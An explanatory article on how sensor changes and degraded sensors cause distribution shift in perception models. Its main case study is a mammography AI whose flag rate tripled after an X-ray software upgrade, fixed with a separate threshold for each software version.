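# Sensor changes and degraded sensors: why development data may not match deployment

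## How a sensor shapes what a model learns

When researchers ran a cancer-detection model on X-ray images from a Scottish breast-screening programme, the share of women it flagged for further tests roughly tripled after the X-ray machines received a software upgrade. The model had not changed.

A perception system is software that turns sensor recordings into judgements about the world, such as "possible cancer" or "pedestrian ahead". Its makers train, tune and test it on development data, which are recordings from particular sensors in a particular condition. Sensor changes continue after that, as hospitals and vehicle makers replace, remove, move or reconfigure their sensors, or install new image-processing software on them. Dirt, glare, ageing, delay or a fault can also degrade a sensor, so that it delivers less or worse information than it did when clean, working and unobstructed. In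 both cases, the system receives inputs whose statistics differ from those of its development data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift.

### From scene to input

A model receives a scene only as a file produced by a chain of optics, electronics and software. In a car's camera, the lens comes first. Its focal length determines how large a pedestrian appears, and its imperfections slightly blur the outline. Aperture and exposure time control how much light reaches the detector, a grid of cells that measure light and add random noise. Each cell usually measures only one colour, so the camera's software fills in the other two, a step called demosaicing. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in unprocessed camera data, lists the steps that traditionally follow: white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, denoising, sharpening and gamma correction (which bends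 the brightness scale). Engineers designed these steps to please human viewers, and errors and losses can build up from one step to the next. Compression into a format such as JPEG then discards more fine detail, and the model's software often resizes the picture before the model processes it.

X-ray machines and lidars emit the radiation they measure. An X-ray tube sends a beam through the body, while a lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Wood (2026), in *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging*, writes the image from such a system as I = D(P(S(X))), where X is the object, S shapes the beam at the source, P describes the beam's passage through the object, and D is the detector, which blurs, samples on a grid and adds noise. The acquisition settings are the choices that control this process, such as dose, exposure, sharpening and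 software version. Outsiders often cannot know all of them because scanner manufacturers keep much of their image processing proprietary, as Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*.

### What changes and what stays the same

The same scene does not give exactly the same recording twice, because the noise differs each time. So it is natural to treat the recording x as a random draw:

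x ~ p(x | scene, sensor)

"Sensor" means the whole chain, including its settings and software. A sensor change alters only this term. The patients and their diseases stay the same, and the pedestrians are in the same places.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a medical image as an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly. A new scanner changes the probability of an image given the anatomy, which they call acquisition shift. A different group of patients changes the probability of the anatomy (population shift), and a disease becoming more common changes the probability of the diagnosis (prevalence shift). These changes often occur together. In one of their examples, a team develops a brain-tumour model on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients, and hospitals then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners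 on patients of other ages.

A new sensor can change some labels (the "true answers") as well as the images. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the outline depends on the scanner, because contrast and resolution affect where the edge seems to be. Labels taken from biopsy results don't depend on which scanner was used.

Some papers, including the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), classify sensor change as "covariate shift", in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The label fits only loosely, because a sensor change can also change the right answer for a given input. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 60 in the old machine's images and a tumour has 80, and new software adds 20 to every value. A brightness of 80 used to mean tumour and now means healthy tissue, so a model that learned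 to flag everything above 70 will flag everybody. A common correction for a changed population is to give more weight to some of the old images, but that cannot help here because none of them shows healthy tissue at 80.

Driving datasets tend to differ in both the city and the car used to collect them, so the effect of a change of sensor is easy to mistake for the effect of a change of place. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) separates the two effects. The cars used to collect nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, have a single lidar on the roof. Commercial buses often have several at the corners, so that the vehicle's body hides less of the surroundings. Even in the same region, the two layouts produce distinct point clouds, and a detector tuned to one layout often does much worse on the other.

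### Why models depend on traits that people cannot see

Training adjusts a model until its errors on the development data are small, but it does not separate image features caused by the patient from those caused by the imaging machine. If every training image has the same noise texture, sharpness and grey-value scale, training gives the model's internal filters values that work for those properties.

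With lidar, the trait a model learns is the spacing of the points. Beams 0.4 degrees apart strike a pedestrian 50 metres away at heights about 35 centimetres apart, which gives roughly five lines of points on an adult. Halving the angle gives about ten. A person would see the same pedestrian in more detail, but to a detector that learned the five-line pattern, it would be a different object. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of lidar detectors between datasets partly to such sampling patterns, which depend on the number of beams and the vertical field of view.

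A camera's position affects where objects appear in the image. With a level camera at height h on a flat road, a pedestrian's feet appear below the horizon by an amount proportional to h/d, where d is the pedestrian's distance from the camera. Raising the camera from 1.5 to 2 metres moves the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away to the image row that previously corresponded to 15 metres. A model can correct for this only if it takes the camera's position into account properly, and not all do. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that detectors built around a sparse set of candidate objects tended to overfit to the training vehicle's cameras, even when they worked mainly in 3D space. Adding information from earlier frames did not fix this.

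Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for subtler traces in 47 vision encoders, general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They trained a simple classifier to predict camera and processing settings from those numbers. In one test they masked the central 95% of each photograph, which removed almost all of its content. For every encoder trained on images paired with text, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, and for some it passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

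The traces also interfere with the task. The same team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and had each encoder match one photograph to its partner. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the query and the wrong candidates came from different types of camera could fall below 85% accuracy when they came from the same type, because it was partly matching photographs by camera.

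Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks learn these traces because they help predict the subject of a photograph. In a large collection of captioned web photographs, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. Traces that correlate with the subject are also simpler to learn than shape.

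They tested the idea by recompressing ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class of object a setting and varied the probability that its images received it. When class and setting were unrelated, the trained network carried almost no recoverable trace of the JPEG setting. As the link grew stronger, that trace became easier to recover, and so did others, such as the camera's make. Once the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link.

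That last result should worry anyone who tests a model on held-out recordings from the same machines that supplied the training set, because using the shortcut raises the score on such a test. The experiment used everyday photographs rather than mammograms, and its strongest ties between sensor and label were artificial. But a hospital that sends its suspicious cases to one scanner would unintentionally create the same kind of tie.

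### How to measure the damage

A screening model gives each case a score, and the system acts on scores above a decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. The threshold trades one against the other. *Self-transfer learning via patches* (2021), a paper on prostate MRI, illustrates the extremes: a threshold of 0.01 marks almost every lesion as significant, which gives very high sensitivity and very low specificity, and 0.99 does the opposite. The recall rate is the share of all people whom the programme calls back for further tests. (It has nothing to do with the machine-learning measure called recall, which is another name for sensitivity.)

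In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, ten have cancer. A model flags nine of those ten and 99 of the 990 healthy women, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and its recall rate is 10.8%. A software upgrade then raises every score by the same amount. At the old threshold, the model now flags all ten women with cancer and 297 healthy women, so sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity falls to 70%, and the recall rate rises to 30.7%.

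A fourth measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It does not change in this example because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the upgrade preserved. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in real data. Their breast-cancer and tissue models kept their AUC on unfamiliar scanners and at unfamiliar hospitals, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold shifted substantially. A good AUC on a new machine is therefore weak evidence that the old threshold is safe there. While old and new machines run side by side, the AUC over all patients together can also fall even if it is unchanged on each machine, because healthy women scanned on the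 new machine score higher than some women with cancer scanned on the old one.

Sensor changes can also worsen how well a model ranks cases. Guo's team trained networks on scans from one manufacturer, or group of manufacturers, and tested them on scans from another. The AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT, where acquisition is more standardised. Most of the MRI drop came from a prostate network trained on Siemens scans, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, close to chance, on other makes. The other three MRI comparisons lost about 0.03 on average. The patients may also have differed between manufacturers, so the scanner may not explain the whole loss.

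Object detectors in vehicles need another measure because they have to locate objects as well as classify them. A detector proposes boxes, each with a score, and a box counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real object of the right class. Boxes are accepted one by one from the highest score down, and the share of accepted boxes that are correct is calculated at each point. Averaging that share over the whole range of sensitivity gives the average precision for one class of object. The mean over all classes is mAP, and a higher value is better. Because position counts, a detector that detects a pedestrian but places her five metres too close may get no credit.

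### Changes that data can repair, and changes that it cannot

After a sensor change, a model can still learn to distinguish two scenes that call for different answers if their recordings differ, but not if the change has made the recordings indistinguishable.

The software that added 20 to every brightness value made a change of the first kind, because subtracting 20 restores the original image. Any contrast curve that keeps different grey values different can also be undone, however strange the result looks. When nobody knows the curve, retraining on new images can compensate for the change instead.

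Sometimes recalibration is enough, which means changing the threshold or rescaling the scores while leaving the images and the model as they are. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at the screening-software company Kheiron, collected scores from a new scanner without knowing any diagnoses. They then stretched the scale of those scores piece by piece until their distribution matched that of the old scanner. On one make of scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, this measure hardly changed, but the correction largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 cases were enough for the correction. Performance could hardly have recovered like this if the new scanners had destroyed the information the model needed.

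The method depends on knowing that a sensor change caused the shift in scores. A real rise in cancers also pushes scores up, and matching the old distribution would remove that rise from the scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the two causes can shift a model's outputs in similar ways, and that a correction meant for one can do serious harm when the cause is the other.

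A lens covered in mud is a change of the second kind. An empty road and a road with a child on it give the same brown image, and more brown images will not help a model tell them apart. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which *Physical Computing at the Data Processing Inequality Limit* (2025) gives as I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). If Y is a recording of the source X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. A model may still guess what is behind the mud from the last few seconds of video, or from what roads usually contain, but that information does not come from the current image.

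Many real cases lie in between. Wood treats an image as a sum of components, each of which the chain passes on at its own strength. Uniform dimming weakens all components equally, but those that drop below the noise can't be recovered in practice. No algorithm can recover components that the chain removes entirely.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on how an image is captured. CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, correctly classified 87.6% of a set of ordinary digital images, but only 49% of photographs taken under varied lighting with automatic exposure. The best method of adapting the model afterwards raised this to 58%. When the camera took 27 exposures of each scene and the system kept the one that produced the most confident prediction, CLIP reached 82% without any adaptation. The camera's settings therefore affected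 accuracy far more than adapting the model did. The automatic exposures may still have contained some of the information the model needed, since full retraining on badly exposed photographs might have recovered more than these light adaptations did.

When a camera's lens is blocked, changing the exposure does not help, and the system has to rely on another sensor. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) derives a limit on how well microphones can replace a failed camera. Let J measure how precisely a sensor can determine a quantity, such as the position of an approaching car. The lowest attainable error variance is 1/(J_sound + J_vision) with both sensors and 1/J_sound without the camera. If vision supplied nine tenths of the total J, losing the camera increases this variance tenfold. Training alongside a camera can teach the system to extract more information from its microphones, but it cannot supply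 information that only the camera would have captured. The derivation also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but heavy rain, for example, can impair both at once.

In such cases, more data is useful only for teaching a system to detect that it has lost its view. If a car's camera is blocked and nothing else covers the same view, the car can only slow down, hand over to the driver or stop, and it has to detect the blockage before it can do any of these. The US investigation of Tesla's cameras concerns this ability.

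## Why the later or degraded sensor is missing from the data

Retraining can compensate for many sensor changes, but only if the developers have recordings from the changed sensor. They usually don't have them when they build the system. Some of the recordings don't exist yet, some come from hospitals or vehicles that nobody sampled, and some were discarded after failing a quality check.

### The wait for outcomes

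A developer training a breast-screening model needs mammograms and a record of which women had cancer. A biopsy can confirm a cancer soon after the scan, but no one can confirm on the day of the scan that a woman is healthy. The radiologists may have missed a tumour, so the developer has to wait to see whether one appears. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mammogram should ideally count as normal only after the woman's next screening visit, and that training sets are therefore at least a few years old. Researchers who evaluate finished systems often accept a shorter wait. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) required at least 12 cancer-free months after a negative result.

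Suppose a programme invites women every three years, and a developer collects mammograms taken from 2020 to 2022. The last of the healthy women return in 2025. If training, testing and approval take one more year, hospitals start using the model in 2026, when the images are four to six years old. The gap grows for as long as hospitals use that version. In Google's study of breast screening in the UK, the gap ran from 2016 to 2023.

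The developer could shorten the wait by adding new cancers as soon as biopsies confirm them. But for the first few years after a scanner replacement, the new machine's images would then include confirmed cancers but no confirmed healthy women. A network trained on the combined data could learn to treat the new machine's noise texture as a sign of cancer. Stojnić and colleagues produced this kind of shortcut with JPEG settings.

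The delay is shorter where experts can determine the correct label from the recording itself. Specialists grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness, from a photograph of the back of the eye. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested Google's retinal model on Thai photographs from 2015 and 2017. A trial of the system in Thai clinics began in December 2018, when the newest photographs were between one and two years old. Annotators can likewise mark the pedestrians in a driving video as soon as they have it.

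### What one country's machines look like

Even a recently collected dataset can lack data from a particular hospital's equipment, because hospitals choose their own machines and how to set them up. Most makers of mammography systems offer a centre up to six styles of image processing that look distinctly different, while others tune the processing on site. An engineer will also change the radiation dose on Siemens machines if the screening unit asks.

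Mackenzie and colleagues surveyed the results of these choices in the UK. They asked 35 medical physics departments, the hospital teams that test X-ray equipment, for data from a routine check. In this check, staff X-ray a phantom, a test object with breast-like structures inside. The image file's header lists the machine's model, software version and many of its settings. Twenty-eight departments sent headers for 498 systems from January 2023 to February 2024. That is most of the machines in the national screening programme.

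| Model | Systems | Software versions | Processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

The software column adds up to 36, so a developer who wanted every pairing of model and software version would have needed images from 36 kinds of machine, not counting differences in processing or dose. The seven Fujifilm systems all ran different software versions, and each of the five screening units that owned them had its own processing settings. GE's machines offered three levels of sharpening, which were used on 81, 32 and 18 systems (the headers of four more did not give the level). One Siemens centre had processing settings that were named after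 the centre and matched no other Siemens machine in the audit.

Dose varied as well. Of the 135 GE systems, 116 used the standard level and 19 a higher one. Of the 75 Siemens systems, only 25 used that manufacturer's standard dose, while 45 used more, including eight at 150% of the standard. The other five used less, as low as 80%, with a technique for thinner breasts that removes the grid that normally blocks scattered X-rays and corrects for the scatter in software. Dose matters to a model because it affects how noisy the image is. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of X-rays, noise relative to signal falls with the square root of the dose, so it is about 18% lower at 150% than at 100%. A higher dose also requires a longer exposure, which gives the woman more time to move and blur the image.

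The grids also differed. All of the Hologic 3Dimensions systems had a grid with parallel strips, while 78% of the older Selenia Dimensions systems had a cellular grid. The two designs may leave different noise patterns in the image.

Mackenzie and colleagues read the headers of test-object images and ran no cancer-detection model, so their audit counts the different set-ups but doesn't show how many would impair a model's performance. Some software updates probably change another part of the machine and don't affect the image. The headers had gaps, and such headers can contain errors. Manufacturers store the same kind of setting in different places, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers. There is some visual evidence that the differences are real. One department X-rayed the same phantom on the same Fujifilm machine five months apart, before and after a change of software and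 processing, and the second image had visibly higher contrast. But processing that adapts to the content of an image may treat a phantom differently from a breast.

Accuracy varies widely between screening studies. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 of them, with about 1.2 million examinations, and found an average AUC of 0.890. They calculated that the AUC in a further study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960. Equipment may account for part of that spread, but the women and the AI products also differed between studies, so the range can't be attributed to scanner settings alone.

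### Machines that arrive after the data

The audit covered only about a year. To see how settings change over time, Mackenzie and colleagues also examined 410 phantom images from 26 Hologic machines, archived by one medical physics department in the south of England between 2011 and 2024. At any one time, those machines ran between two and six software versions. One version had been in use for ten years when the record ended, while others disappeared after a year or two. The record also includes the upgrade behind the jump in women flagged in Scotland.

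Hospitals may still run a version from a decade ago, so a developer can't solve the problem by keeping only the latest images. The version number also doesn't specify every processing option. Hologic stores these options in a header field that grew from 11 entries in the earliest versions to 145 in the latest. Machines with the same or closely related versions had up to five different combinations of values in this field. Mackenzie and colleagues do not know whether those combinations change the image.

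Some of the machines in the audit went on sale too late to appear in older datasets. Hologic introduced the 3Dimensions in 2017, and by the time of the audit it was the most common model, with 155 of the 498 systems (31%). A team that finished collecting mammograms in 2016 could not have included images from it, however many hospitals it had approached. A car maker can drive prototypes with next year's camera before it sells the car, but a company that writes software for other firms' scanners may first get access to a new machine when a customer installs it.

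Hospitals also rarely store unprocessed mammograms for long. A mammography machine produces an unprocessed image first and then a processed one for the radiologist. The unprocessed image holds more information and changes less from one software version to the next, so Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong argument for training on it. But AI companies have designed their products for processed images, largely because those are the ones they can get. Switching would require hospitals to save both versions and build a separate route for sending the unprocessed one to the model.

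### Why a million frames can be too few

Dirt, glare and faults are different because they degrade the same sensor that recorded the rest of the data. A car that drives for long enough will record them, but they are hard to collect because they seldom occur.

If something obstructs the view in 0.1% of a hypothetical set of one million frames from a car's camera, only 1,000 frames are available to cover mud, raindrops, frost, condensation, scratches, low sun, oncoming headlights, dead pixels and every other fault. If those frames are split evenly among ten kinds of fault, and between day and night, each combination gets 50 frames.

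Even 50 is generous, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At ten frames per second, a splash of mud that stays on the lens for 20 seconds appears in 200 frames. Five such splashes could account for all thousand frames, leaving the model with five examples of mud and no other kind of degradation.

If one frame in 20 contains a pedestrian, 50 of the obstructed frames do. If the developers set aside a tenth of the data for testing, about five of those end up in the test set. If the detector's true miss rate on such frames is m, and the frames are independent, it has a (1 − m)⁵ chance of finding the pedestrians in all five. That chance is still 5% when m is 0.45, so a perfect test result doesn't rule out a detector that misses nearly half of the pedestrians in obstructed frames.

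Failures on obstructed frames would not be noticeable in the overall score either. A detector that is right on 99% of clear frames and wrong on every obstructed one is still right on 98.9% of all frames.

These frames are also hard to label. If mud on the lens hides a child, an annotator told to draw a box around every visible pedestrian draws nothing, and the frame enters the training set as an empty road. Training then pushes the detector towards reporting an empty road whenever the lens is dirty, which is dangerous. Copying the box from a frame just before the splash avoids that mistake, but it trains the detector to find a child who isn't visible in the picture. Labelling the frame "view blocked" is more accurate than either, provided someone defines how much dirt counts as blocked.

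People disagree about such limits even in a controlled setting. In the Thai retinal test, the local graders' judgments of whether a photograph was good enough to grade often differed from the output of Google's model. Retinal specialists reviewed about 1,000 of these disputed photographs for each of two conditions. For retinopathy, they agreed with the model in 71.5% of cases and with the local grader in the rest. For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, they agreed with each about equally often.

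### How a quality filter removes what is left

The people who prepare a dataset usually remove poor recordings because nobody can reliably label a picture without seeing what is in it. When poor recordings are already rare, removing them can leave few or none in the dataset.

Suppose the developers of the driving dataset apply an automatic filter that removes 90% of the obstructed frames and the 2% of clear frames that are blurred or dark. The filter discards 900 obstructed frames and 19,980 clear ones, leaving 100 obstructed frames among about 979,000. Obstructed frames fall from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 9,800, a change the developers could easily overlook because the whole dataset shrinks by only 2.1%. The remaining obstructed frames are also likely to be the mildest cases. About five of them contain a pedestrian, and the test set will have one or none of those five.

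Google's retinal model has a filter of this kind built in, because it estimates whether a photograph is gradable as well as grading disease. For the Thai test, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues began with 29,943 photographs and left out 4,595, or 15%, because the model, the local grader or both had judged them too poor to grade for retinopathy. They had allowed for 20% when they calculated how many patients they needed. On the remaining photographs, the model had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 95.7% for retinopathy of at least moderate severity, compared with 74.0% and 98.2% for the local graders.

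The photographs came from cameras by six manufacturers, which suggests that the model could handle a fair amount of variety in hardware. But those accuracy figures apply only to photographs that both the model and the local grader had accepted. The specialists who supplied the reference grades for retinopathy did not review the rest, so nobody can calculate from this study how accurate the model would have been on them. A later team also could not use them to train a disease model without first diagnosing each eye.

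In a clinic, the filter affects patients directly. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial that began in December 2018, in which nine Thai primary-care sites used the system on 7,651 patients. The sites referred 31.5% of them to a specialist. The four grounds for referral were retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and an ungradable photograph.

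The same system had screened more than 600,000 people in India by 2025. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues, many of them from Google, drew a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken at 45 sites there between 2019 and 2023. Staff at these sites could take up to three photographs of each eye, and if all of them failed, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. The system still rejected 20.9% of the sample as ungradable for retinopathy, while panels of three ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The system must therefore have rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade.

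The designers deliberately set the filter's threshold to protect the accuracy of the grading that follows, and on gradable photographs the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. The sites referred anyone with an ungradable eye, so these patients did not go home with a negative result. However, they had to make another visit, often unnecessarily, and the hospitals had to see them.

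A photograph can be rejected because of the patient's eye rather than the camera or operator. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect cloudy lenses and pupils that did not open fully, though they had no pictures of the front of the eye to check. A cloudy lens in the eye affects a photograph much as a dirty camera lens does, and a filter that measures only image quality removes both kinds of photograph.

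Filtering out poor images also changes which patients remain. People over 60 made up 33.8% of the Indian sample, but only 28.9% of the photographs that the system accepted. If the developers trained the next version on accepted photographs alone, its training data would contain fewer poor images and fewer old people. Google has since drawn a similar lesson from its work on this system. Its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* recommends that training data vary in both quality and patient demography, as they do in the real world. To achieve this, developers have to keep recordings that a filter would normally delete.

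## When the software of the same X-ray machine is upgraded

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested Mia, Kheiron's commercial cancer-detection model, on 55,916 breast screening examinations from NHS Grampian, the public health service for the Aberdeen area. The examinations came from one three-year screening cycle, April 2016 to March 2019. The programme's radiologists had called back 5.0% of these women and found 450 cancers. All the images came from five X-ray machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers initially knew of no differences between them.

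The same version of Mia gave every examination a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron ran the model without seeing the diagnoses. Data scientists at the University of Aberdeen then linked the scores to the outcomes in a secure database that Kheiron could not access. Because the images were old, Mia's output did not affect any woman's care.

### A threshold that was wrong from the start

The first problem, which had little to do with the upgrade, was Mia's decision threshold. At 0.1117, the value Kheiron had set in advance, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women. It caught 97.3% of the cancers, but its specificity was only 52.7%. The AUC was 0.95, so Mia generally scored women with cancer higher than women without it, but the threshold was wrong for these machines.

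Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, only on machines such as the older Lorad Selenia. Other collections also contain more examinations from the older machine. In the roughly 40,000 examinations described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026), a single software combination on the Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8%. The Selenia Dimensions accounts for 1.8% with software version 1.7 and 2.5% with version 1.8, the two versions in use in Aberdeen.

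The upgrade from 1.7 to 1.8 can't explain Mia flagging 47.7% of examinations, because only one machine, unit 4, ran version 1.8 for most of the cycle. Unit 4 supplied 8,541 of the 45,444 examinations in the final test. To reach 47.7%, even if Mia had flagged all of those, it must also have flagged 36% of the rest, nearly all of which came from machines with the old software.

To correct the threshold, Kheiron received a separate set of 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. It chose a new value of 0.2938 for the whole site.

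### How the upgrade dates revealed the cause

With the new threshold in place, the researchers plotted the share of women that Mia flagged each month on each machine. On four of the five machines, the share jumped and stayed high. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in months with the old software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new software.

The rate jumped on unit 4 in about September 2016, on unit 1 in February 2019, on unit 2 in March 2019 and on unit 3 in May 2019 (the archive continued past the end of the three-year cycle). A change in the women attending, or in Mia itself, would probably have affected all the machines together, but unit 4 had the higher rate for more than two years before any other machine did. The researchers found from the image headers that each jump coincided with the machine's move from software version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit,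 kept version 1.7 throughout.

This is strong evidence, because the same experiment took place on four machines on different dates. It can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of anything else that engineers may have adjusted on the same visit. De Vries and colleagues also didn't establish which part of the upgrade affected Mia, and report only that it included several enhancements that could alter the images.

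The radiologists' results changed little after the upgrade, so they gave no warning of a problem. Before the upgrade, the first of the two radiologists who read each examination called back between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month. Afterward, the range was 2.5% to 7.9%. It widened because the extreme months after the upgrade had few women in them: the 7.9% was 13 of 164 women. The first reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%.

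People and models are often sensitive to different properties of an image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with a combination of models from an open competition on 28,278 mammograms. When X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the models' specificity was 4.5% lower, while the radiologists' did not measurably change. Pressing the breast harder was associated with slightly worse performance for the radiologists but not for the models. These are correlations in past data, though the analysis adjusted for several clinical factors. They suggest that radiologists' approval of the images after an upgrade isn't enough for a hospital to conclude that its AI software will still perform well on them.

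### Why a small shift in scores has a large effect

An invented example shows how an upgrade could triple the number of women flagged without making the model worse at ranking them. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy women and 2.3 for women with cancer, and that the model flags scores above 1.28. (Mia's real scores run from 0 to 1, but the principle is the same.) An upgrade either adds 0.76 to every score or subtracts 0.76 from it. The table gives the results for 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, about the rate in Aberdeen.

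| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Share of all women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 995 (10%) | 68 (85%) | 12 | 10.6% |
| Up by 0.76 | 2,991 (30%) | 77 (96%) | 3 | 30.7% |
| Down by 0.76 | 205 (2%) | 48 (60%) | 32 | 2.5% |

The upward shift has such a large effect because many healthy women score just below the threshold. About a fifth of healthy women score between 0.52 and 1.28, and the shift moves all of them above the threshold. The AUC is about 0.95 in every row because all the scores move by the same amount.

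In Aberdeen the scores rose, which is easier to notice than a fall. Thousands of extra flags mean more work for radiologists and, if they act on them, needless tests and worry for healthy women. A fall in scores would at first look like an improvement, because false alarms would drop by four fifths. Radiologists reading the same images would catch some of the 20 additional cancers the model missed, but a programme that had replaced one of its readers with the model would have fewer chances to catch them. The rest would come to light only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening, up to three years later. A hospital that monitors the share of women flagged should therefore investigate a sudden fall as urgently as a rise.

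The real shift was probably less regular. De Vries and colleagues published one AUC for the whole archive and none for each software version, so their figures don't prove that the ranking stayed exactly the same after the upgrade. The best evidence that it stayed largely the same is that moving the threshold worked.

### A separate threshold for each software version

Kheiron divided its labelled examinations by software version and calculated a threshold for each. It used 9,672 examinations with 118 cancers from before the upgrade, and 6,341 with 97 cancers from after it. The rule was to choose the threshold p that minimises

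|TPR(p) − 1 + FPR(p)|

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the specificity. The expression is therefore the gap between sensitivity and specificity, and the rule picks the point where the two are equal. In the invented example, it would choose 1.15, halfway between the two groups, and after the upward shift it would choose 1.91. Both measures would be 87.5% in either case. For Mia, the rule gave 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8.

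The data for the new version included so few cancers that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 more from unit 4. With only 97 cancers, each one still changes the measured sensitivity by about one percentage point. The researchers also had to count women as healthy without waiting three years for a clear follow-up screening. This probably had little effect on the specificity, because only about three in every 1,000 women in the archive developed a cancer between screenings.

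On the examinations kept for testing, which contained 303 cancers, the results were as follows.

| | Cancers flagged | Specificity | Share of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First radiologist | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 flags but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Most of this improvement came from correcting the preset value, while the separate thresholds dealt with the additional jump that version 1.8 had caused. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first radiologist, and more than the 9% that UK standards allow for a programme with two readers and an arbiter. But it also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that the programme had missed and that were found between screenings.

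The repair's performance on the new software is less certain than the totals suggest. Unit 4 is the best guide because it ran version 1.8 for most of the cycle. Its specificity was 87.3%, close to that of the other machines. But so many of its cancers were used to set the threshold that only 31 remained for the test. Mia flagged 26 of them (83.9%, 95% confidence interval 66.3% to 94.5%).

Collecting the labelled cases is also slow. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, it takes about 12,000 examinations to find 97, or nearly eight months of screening on all five Aberdeen machines. If Mia had been in use, it would have flagged too many women during that time. The hospital would have to start again after the next upgrade that changed the scores, and Mackenzie and colleagues found that software versions on UK machines varied over time. Differences between manufacturers' machines can require the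 same remedy, and *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports separate thresholds for each device in a Swiss programme.

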